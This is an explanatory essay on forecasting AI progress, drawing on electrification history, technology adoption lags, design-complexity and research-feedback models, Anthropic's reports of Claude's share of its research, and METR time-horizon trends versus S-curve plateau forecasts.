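According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines about two years later. But *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Motors took about two more decades to supply half.

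Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electric motors replaced. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a visitor in 1895 found one motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, owners gave each small group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and finally they gave every machine its own motor.

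Most of the benefit came with that last step. Machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. They could also put up single-storey buildings with lighter walls, and change one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. Electricity from the utilities also remained expensive until after 1914. Firms built new plants in the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

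Productivity rose at the same time. In Devine's figures, output per hour of factory work increased by 12 per cent in the decade to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the decade after. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by 52 per cent in that second decade. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

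Electricity was not the only possible cause of the growth in American factory productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and factory wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher in real terms than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to save labour. British factories adopted the same technology later and caught up with the American level of electrification by the end of the 1930s, but their productivity grew much more slowly than American productivity had in the 1920s. *Electrical Systems in Retrospect and Prospect* adds that steam took about a hundred years to overtake water power in America. The forty years that electricity took are therefore a poor basis for assuming a standard delay.

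David and Wright thought the history of electrification showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. They did not think it could show how fast computers would spread or whether productivity would surge, because both depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) can help show how typical the electrical case was, because it covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn used the later growth in each technology's use to estimate a country's adoption lag, the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in that country. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to a 1788 patent and estimate that the technology reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

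The average lag across all the technologies was 45 years. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 version, the average was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39, so one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 8 years to 86. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation and differences between countries for only 18 per cent. This is unhelpful for forecasting AI, because forecasters don't know what a new technology's average lag will be.

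Adoption lags shortened over time. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later reached countries about 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and the trend was nearly the same before and after 1950. They point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely. At that rate, a 47-year lag would disappear in about 110 years.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent ones, and found an average of 41 years. The table shows some of the paper's estimates.

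| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies spread very quickly, but solar power took longer to spread than electricity did, so newer technologies don't always spread faster. The measured lag also depends on which date is treated as the start. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. A forecaster could count AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which makes it 70 years old, or from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which makes it almost four.

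Some of the shortening in adoption lags is probably an artefact of the data. Comin and Hobijn's data ended in 2003, and they included a country only if it had more than ten years of records for the technology. If the internet dates from 1983, a country that first used it in 1998 could not appear in the sample, so its long lag could not raise the average. This exaggerates how fast the newest technologies spread. It is less likely to explain the fall in lags from railways to cars, since both had more than a century of possible data.

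An adoption lag measures the time until a technology arrives, which is roughly where David's account begins. American factories had electric motors within about two years of the first power stations, but the long wait for productivity gains came afterwards. Fink and colleagues measured how intensively countries used each technology once it had arrived. They estimate that developing economies use the internet less than half as intensively as advanced ones, even though the adoption lag was only six years. Forecasters who quote 45 years as the time a technology takes to pay off are therefore misreading an adoption lag.

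### The case for a slow effect

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI will follow the older pattern. It argues that AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations can change. "Normal" doesn't mean that the effects will be small, since the essay counts electricity and the internet as normal too. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation by the wider society. A language model belongs to the first stage and a code editor built on it to the second. Every stage has speed limits, and Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades, as they did with factory electrification.

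Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on any particular model being weak. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, they told readers that disappointment with it was a poor reason to agree with them, because a better model would face the same institutional obstacles.

Narayanan also doubts that adoption is getting faster, because although 40 per cent of American adults may use generative AI, they use it for only something like an hour of the working week. If 40 per cent of workers used AI for one hour in forty and were 30 per cent more productive during that hour, total output would rise by only 0.3 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict Comin and Hobijn's data on lags, since they measured when a technology arrived and he is measuring how much people use it.

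Current figures show the same difference. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In a US Census Bureau survey, about 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function in November 2025, and 22 per cent did in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI by early 2031. An S-curve through the same two points reaches half in late 2029. Both dates are rough because they are based on only two rounded percentages.

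Neither figure measures a change in production. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as a weekly user, and a firm that uses AI only to draft job advertisements counts the same as one that has reorganised its whole business. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute because they already have a phone and the internet. A bank that wants AI to approve loans has to reorganise, much as factories did when they moved their machines out from under the shaft. It has to connect the AI to customer records, decide who answers for the AI's mistakes, satisfy regulators and change what its staff do.

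Company earnings suggest that few firms have got that far. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In August 2026 McKinsey put the share reporting any effect at 37 per cent, no higher than before. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that firms are closer to where factories were in 1900 than in the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but a technology that was going to disappoint would look much the same at this stage.

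### Replies to the comparison

Managers had to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system might require much less reorganisation. If it could do a whole office job, it might learn the firm's existing procedures as a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody sells such a system and that a firm would still have to trust it. That is a fair description of the present, but it implies that the speed of adoption depends partly on how capable AI becomes, which the history of electric motors can't predict.

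In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But she objects that they infer that AI belongs with past technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually, which doesn't follow. Her logic is sound, because gradual effects can still add up to a very large change, and nobody could tell from a slow first decade how large. Some of the disagreement is about the word "normal", though, because their definition already includes technologies as important as electricity.

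Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the pace of advances in a technology's capabilities follows a different logic from the pace of its adoption. An economist in 1900 who counted the motors in factories would have had good reason to expect little productivity growth for some years, but the count would not have shown how powerful generators would become. Likewise, the share of firms using AI is useful evidence about output and jobs over the next few years, but it provides very little evidence about what the best AI system will be able to do in 2030.

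Capability and adoption aren't completely separate. Developers pay for training partly with money from customers, so slow adoption could eventually limit what they can afford. A participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum discussion, reports that Narayanan expects AGI to arrive only after extensive use of AI in the real world, which would tie capability to adoption more closely. This may be true, but it is a claim about how AI systems learn, so records of railways and telephones can't confirm or refute it. The same participant says Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, which is a test of capability much more than of adoption.

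Some effects of a technology require very little adoption. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which a handful of governments used to change international relations although no ordinary firm used them. Similarly, an AI company can use a new system for its own research as soon as it has one, and a criminal group needs only one capable system to attack a hospital's computers, even if the hospital is years away from using AI.

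## Why technologies might behave alike, and how AI differs

The history of costs, jumps and adoption describes how earlier technologies behaved, but extending it to AI also requires knowing why. A dialysis machine and a microchip work on entirely different principles, so if they improve in similar ways, the cause probably has something to do with how people look for improvements. There are three main explanations of this kind, and two of them conflict.

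### The amount of search

Rohin Shah listed several ways to test whether engineers trail nature by a constant factor, and he also sketched a theory of why they might. Evolution and engineering look for good designs by very different means, but he suggested that what he called optimisation power, the share of possible designs that a searcher has effectively covered, might describe both. If both searchers are far from the best possible design, and the range of possible designs is large and complex, performance would depend mainly on how much searching each had done and hardly at all on the field.

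If Shah is right, engineers should trail nature by about the same factor in every field at any given date, and the gaps should close at similar speeds. This prediction applies only to metrics that evolution selected for and engineers tried to improve, and it stops applying near a physical limit. For example, a solar panel that already converts a fifth of the light that reaches it can't become ten times more efficient.

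If the sketch is right, forecasters could use kidneys and cameras to estimate how far computers trail the brain. But it assumes that a given amount of search achieves about as much in one field as in another.

### The complexity of the design

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues reject that assumption. In their model, a technology consists of many parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. An inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and the parts that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of those parts falls.

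Suppose each change affects d parts, including the one the inventor picked. After a large number of attempts, t, the cost of the whole technology follows this formula:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. The cost falls more slowly when each change affects more parts. The total number of parts does not change the long-run rate.

To see why, suppose a part could cost anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, which corresponds to γ = 1, and its present cost is 0.1. If no other part depends on it, one attempt in ten will lower its cost. If three such parts must change together, their new costs have to add up to less than 0.3 for the total to fall, which happens in only about one attempt in 220.

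With γ = 1 and d = 1, each doubling of the number of attempts halves the cost. With d = 3, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79. This cuts it by about 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that early studies of experience curves treated as standard. Making the technology ten times cheaper takes ten times as many attempts in the simple design and a thousand times as many in the more complex one.

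In real designs, some parts have many more connections than others. The part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost, and its value of d sets the long-run rate of improvement. If there is only one such part, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply when somebody improves it. If several parts are equally hard to improve, their improvements average out and progress looks steady. The model can therefore produce both smooth cost curves and sudden drops, even when people work equally hard.

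If production is a fair substitute for the number of attempts, the experience curves for transistors, solar panels and wind turbines imply values of γd of about 1.2, 2.6 and 14. The order is plausible, since a transistor is a simple device and the blades, gearbox and tower of a turbine all have to suit one another. But nobody worked out these values from the designs, and any rate of progress will fit the model if one can choose γd afterwards. McNerney and colleagues propose testing the model with the charts engineers already draw of which parts depend on which, for example in a car's brakes. Researchers could count the connections and check whether more complex designs improved more slowly. McNerney and colleagues warn that γ is hard to measure separately, and acknowledge that real inventors, unlike those in the model, learn from earlier attempts and sometimes reorganise the whole design.

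Though rough, the model counts against a constant gap with nature. Suppose evolution has made a million times as many attempts as engineers, and both face designs of the same complexity. Nature's lead in orders of magnitude is then 6 divided by γd. With the three values above, that lead would be about five orders of magnitude, a little over two, and less than half of one. Shah's sketch would hold only if the devices compared happened to have similar complexity.

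The model also implies that costs fall by a constant percentage each year only while the number of attempts grows by a constant percentage each year. If inventors instead make the same number of attempts every year and γd is 1, a technology that took 10 years to reach a certain cost will need another 90 to become ten times cheaper.

### Competition

If many people are already trying to improve a metric, they have probably found most of the easy large gains. We should therefore expect small steps on the metrics that people care about and larger jumps on those they neglect, which fits the pattern in AI Impacts' survey. A commenter on Sempere's estimate of how often technologies jump gave printing as an example. Before the printing press, scribes spent about 25,000 person-years of labour each year producing some 50,000 manuscripts. Presumably they put very little of that effort into finding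 a better method, so a large improvement was still available.

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a good example of what happens when many people try to improve a single measure. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied the contest's records. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4 per cent each. METR roughly estimates that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

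Competition can also keep value for money changing smoothly when a technical measure jumps. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make one that fast. Bullet speed would then jump, but buyers would pay so much more that value for money would barely change. Similarly, nuclear weapons brought an enormous improvement in energy per weight, but not clearly in energy per dollar.

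The argument depends on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is before they reach it. If nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to run a company, nobody can work out how much to spend on reaching that level. Competition also explains only how large the steps are, not how fast they come.

### What is different about AI

The table lists five features of AI that might stop it from following earlier technologies.

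| Feature of AI | Pattern it could break | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| It can speed up its own research | Steady rate of progress | Faster |
| Spending and computation have grown unusually fast | Steady rate of progress | Slower once that growth ends |
| Copying software costs almost nothing | Slow adoption | Faster |
| Capability has no natural unit | Any pattern in rates or jumps | Unclear |
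| Usefulness may appear at a threshold | Many small steps | Larger jumps |

**Spending and computation.** The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010. By comparison, cumulative production of solar panels grew by about 37 per cent a year. AI may therefore have improved quickly because developers made so many more attempts each year, rather than because it is easy to improve. If so, progress should slow once spending can no longer grow so fast.

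Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of computation, because some of the most important ones work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training computation. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing to capability until developers have more computation. The causation may also run the other way. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have the computation for them, and they might have found other methods if computation had been scarce.

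**Copying.** The inventor of a better turbine has to build a factory before anyone can use it, but an AI developer can run a new system on existing chips. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system, so the chips used for training can run many copies. For example, a developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days could use the same chips to run about 12,000 copies of a system that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain.

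As with audio players, easy copying doesn't create a jump by itself. It removes the manufacturing time that slows the adoption of other products, but a bank or a hospital still has to reorganise to use AI. The effect could be larger inside AI companies, which can add AI agents faster than any company could hire people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026.

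**Units.** Engineers measure the output of solar panels in watts and the speed of aircraft in miles per hour, but AI capability has no such unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one of the usual substitutes, combines many benchmark results into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Whether this is a large improvement depends on how much capability a point represents. Cunningham and colleagues find it convenient to define capability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale the same 16 points are an almost nine-million-fold improvement.

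Progress that looks steady on the index is therefore exponential on the other scale, so a comparison with the cost of solar panels depends partly on which scale the forecaster chooses. This makes claims that AI is accelerating or jumping less reliable, but it doesn't bias them in a particular direction. The best solution is to measure something that already has a unit, such as dollars or hours of work.

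**Thresholds.** AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which might improve gradually until they can suddenly reach the next island. People do nearly all the world's intellectual work, so AI might cross a similar threshold when it becomes slightly better than they are. But AI Impacts argues that there is no single point at which AI overtakes everybody, because people's skills vary widely and the comparison between person and machine differs from task to task.

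That reply is convincing where a machine can take over tasks one at a time and each task is valuable on its own, but less so where the work is useless until every task is done. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks in which doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another or, in the strictest version, can't make up for it at all. If AI did a share s of the tasks at no cost, the same budget would produce progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half of the tasks would double the speed, automating 90 per cent would increase it tenfold, and automating 99 per cent a hundredfold.

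Because of bottlenecks, most of the gain in this model comes from automating the last few tasks, so a smooth increase in AI's abilities could end in a rapid increase in the speed of research. People usually cite bottlenecks as a reason to expect AI to have slow effects, and in this model they do hold progress back until only a few tasks are left to automate.

### When progress speeds itself up

Economists have a standard model of research that can show how much it matters that AI can do AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and R the amount of research going into them. Then:

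growth rate of A = R^a × A^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If a is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. A smaller value means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder further improvements become as the easier ones run out.

When people do all the research, R grows only if somebody hires more of them. AI could change this, because a better system can do more research. In the simplest case, R rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b). Progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller.

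Suppose a − b is 0.2. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is 2^0.2 times as high, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten take 5.8 years, and the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within 7.7 years. No real technology could do that, so something would have to interrupt the process, but progress could be very fast before then. If a − b is −0.3 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If the first again takes a year, ten take about 30 years, and the tenth alone takes more than six.

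A fairly small difference between the exponents therefore determines whether there is an explosion or a gradual slowdown. The history of other technologies could be useful here because it provides evidence on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Wherever they looked, effort was rising substantially and each researcher was achieving much less. Their best-known example is Moore's law. When they wrote, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Nintil, a blog, mentions a later study that extended the method beyond the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

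Bloom and colleagues explain that exponential growth came from large increases in research effort, which offset the falling productivity of research. The smooth curves in the cost data therefore do not mean that a technology will keep improving at the same rate with the same effort. The design-complexity model leads to the same conclusion.

The chip example is weaker evidence against self-sustaining acceleration in AI research than skeptics sometimes assume. If density doubled about every two years, it doubled roughly 20 times over the period, while the 18-fold increase in researchers amounts to only a little over four doublings. That increase was enough to keep the growth rate constant, so b in the formula would be only about a fifth of a. If better chips had increased the amount of chip research in proportion, progress would have accelerated sharply. It didn't, because companies still had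 to employ people to do the research.

Bloom and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that b is above zero in many fields, which means improvements get harder to find. But an acceleration requires only that a is larger than b once machines supply the research. Whether a is larger depends on how hard AI is to improve and how much research AI can do. The history of other technologies can at best give a rough idea of the first.

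### Estimates for AI

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the feedback in AI directly. They ask whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding people and computation. In their version, R doesn't have to rise in exact proportion to A, so they need three numbers.

One is the return to research, which corresponds to a/b. They assume that algorithms have improved about threefold a year, while the people and computation going into research have also grown about threefold, so the ratio is about 1. The chip example implies a much higher ratio, about 5, but Bloom and colleagues counted only researchers, so the two are not directly comparable.

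Another number measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. The last number measures how much each extra point increases a developer's research effort. With the other two fixed, each point has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

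Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points since February 2025, which gives about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would increase research effort by about 48 per cent, less than the 100 per cent needed to keep progress from slowing. They conclude that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

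The conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would lower the 9 per cent estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent a point. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research input still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research input may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

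Two of the paper's nine authors call the calculation "very loose" in a METR research note (2026). They write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading of their results, because the calculation helps identify what to measure but is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI is on.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still matter a good deal. On the paper's central figures, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain a little over half as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. If developers kept adding people and computation at the same rate, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without feedback. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would badly underestimate progress, even without an explosion.

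Any acceleration might also be brief. Suppose half of the computation in training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in the first, overall efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have noted that agents contribute to leading research but only pick the low-hanging fruit. In the NanoGPT contest, where people had already made most of the easy improvements, METR found that the agents it tested had made only small contributions.

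Progress could also accelerate in the narrow skills that AI research requires without accelerating elsewhere. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI systems can practise that kind of work very efficiently. Checking whether a system has good judgement about which questions to study is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future than a broad one. If the acceleration is narrow, an economy-wide forecast based on the NanoGPT record, for example, would be far too optimistic.

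### What AI companies report

Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its own research Claude does. Mint reports that the company used a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. By August, Claude had reached AL4 in 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At that level, the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI at least collaborated closely with people, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

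Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The strict version of Jones's model suggests how AI could lead a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If AI did 26 per cent of research tasks instantly and the rest went no faster than before, research would speed up by only about 35 per cent. The comparison is rough, because people still supervise the 26 per cent that AI leads, and AI also helps with much of the remainder.

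Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure what the index tracks, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its product appear capable. AI's role has probably grown substantially since February, even if 26 per cent is inaccurate, because the index has risen so steeply. But the index doesn't measure how much research Anthropic would have completed without Claude, which the feedback model requires.

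### The case that AI is not special

AI Impacts was unconvinced that feedback would make AI different, arguing that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything else. For example, computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, yet Bloom and colleagues found that each improvement in chips needed more researchers than the last.

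The best reply is that earlier feedback loops all depended on people for most of the work. Software could check a circuit, but engineers still had to decide what to build, so the number of engineers limited the pace. A system that could do every part of the research would remove that limit. The rarity of past explosions is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because people were a bottleneck in all the past cases. It is still relevant to AI today, because people are still a bottleneck in AI research.

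Another argument for treating AI as special comes from evolution. Humans achieve far more than other apes, although their lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards. If a small change in the brain had such a large effect, a small change in an AI system might do the same. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for success at physics or building cities, so it could easily have missed a large gain in those abilities. AI developers do try to improve the abilities people value, so they should find intermediate versions first. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, not to individual brains vastly better than a chimpanzee's.

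A related argument is that if a modestly larger brain made such a difference, more hardware might suddenly make AI far more capable. AI Impacts replies that developers would notice such a cheap way to improve their systems, and would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time those systems approached human ability. Gains from larger training runs have since been fairly smooth, which supports this reply.

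AI Impacts wrote that it would take the feedback argument more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models of the current relationships suggested very fast growth. Cunningham and colleagues have now built a quantitative model of these relationships. Their central estimate is a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, but replacing one uncertain input with another published estimate raises it above the threshold.

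## Whether AI's own trends will flatten as earlier ones did

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with kidneys, solar panels and steamships can extend AI's own trend lines instead. The usual objection is that other technologies' trends also looked exponential until they levelled off. Epidemics follow this kind of S-curve, or sigmoid, because each patient infects several others at first, but later most of the people a patient meets have already had the disease. Nothing can grow exponentially for ever, so AI's trends must flatten at some point, but the forecaster needs to know whether they will do so soon.

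### Aircraft and solar panels

The best historical case for expecting a plateau is the airspeed record. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander attributes it to three or four generations of engine. Propeller aircraft got faster until they neared their limit, then turbojets replaced them and did the same. He identifies the last generation as ramjets, which reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The Lockheed SR-71 set that record in 1976 and still holds it.

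Each engine had its own S-curve, but the speed record kept rising as long as somebody had a better engine ready. It stopped rising when no government or company wanted to pay for the next one. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine, and a good economist could have seen that nobody would fund its successor. Neither could have worked this out from the curve. The plateau also depends on the metric, since only the speed of crewed jets levelled off, and ballistic missiles were already several times faster.

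Solar power is the best example of a trend that continued long after forecasters expected it to flatten. Alexander reproduces a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares the growth of solar power with successive forecasts from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency expected new installations to level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly predicting that the fall was about to slow. Both organizations were right that the trend had a limit, but they kept expecting it to be reached too soon.

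Both sides chose their examples knowing how they turned out, so neither set shows how often trends flatten. Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, more systematically followed 14 technologies in four markets, including printers and computer memory. For most of them, performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, rather than following a single S-curve. A forecaster who took the first flat stretch for the ceiling would therefore often have been wrong.

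Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest the same thing. Forecasts that extended the trend were not clearly too optimistic, as they would have been if falling costs usually levelled off within a decade. Fourteen technologies is a small sample, and Farmer and Lafond's was a favourable one. Still, these studies give no reason to expect an established trend to flatten in any particular year.

### How METR measures time horizons

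The AI trend people argue about most is the one in METR's chart of time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the task's length:

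p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it works on them, and AI models usually finish several times faster than people.

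Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are around four months.

Critics have found several weaknesses in the chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of the original 170 tasks take people 30 seconds or less. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that the best models had reached in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The results also apply mainly to software. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

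Noisy measurements are the main obstacle to detecting a slowdown. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that their margins of error are narrow enough to show a trend over several years but too wide to show a change over a few months.

### A forecast that the curve would flatten

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data were just as consistent with a plateau. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its turning point was far in the future.

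They also proposed a model with two parts, because they thought one technology had taken over from another. Developers first improved language models by making them larger and training them on more data. From late 2024 they also trained models to reason at length before answering. The two improvements multiply:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In the model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one reaches its turning point, much as the airspeed record kept rising through several kinds of engine. When they fitted the model, they estimated turning points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential line until about 3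 July 2026 and then levelled off.

An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point, so the single curve's plateau can be calculated from its height there. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August, at 137 minutes. The curve must therefore have been at about two hours at its turning point in June, which puts its ceiling at around four hours.

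The single S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Measured in minutes, a ten-minute error counts equally for every model, although it is 7 per cent of GPT-5's horizon and 250 per cent of GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes. The comparison therefore favours a curve that fits the latest few models, even if it fits the earlier ones badly. The S-curve also has an extra parameter to adjust.

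Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested their models only on the data used to fit them. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and mainly wanted to show that forecasts of it were fragile.

### What happened next

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month the paper appeared, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more that spring. Part of the increase came from the enlarged task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about six hours, half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6.

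METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, was also too slow. Doubling GPT-5's 214 minutes from August 2025 gives about seven hours for March 2026, less than METR measured when it tested Mythos Preview that month. People who extended the trend underestimated progress, though by less than those who expected a plateau.

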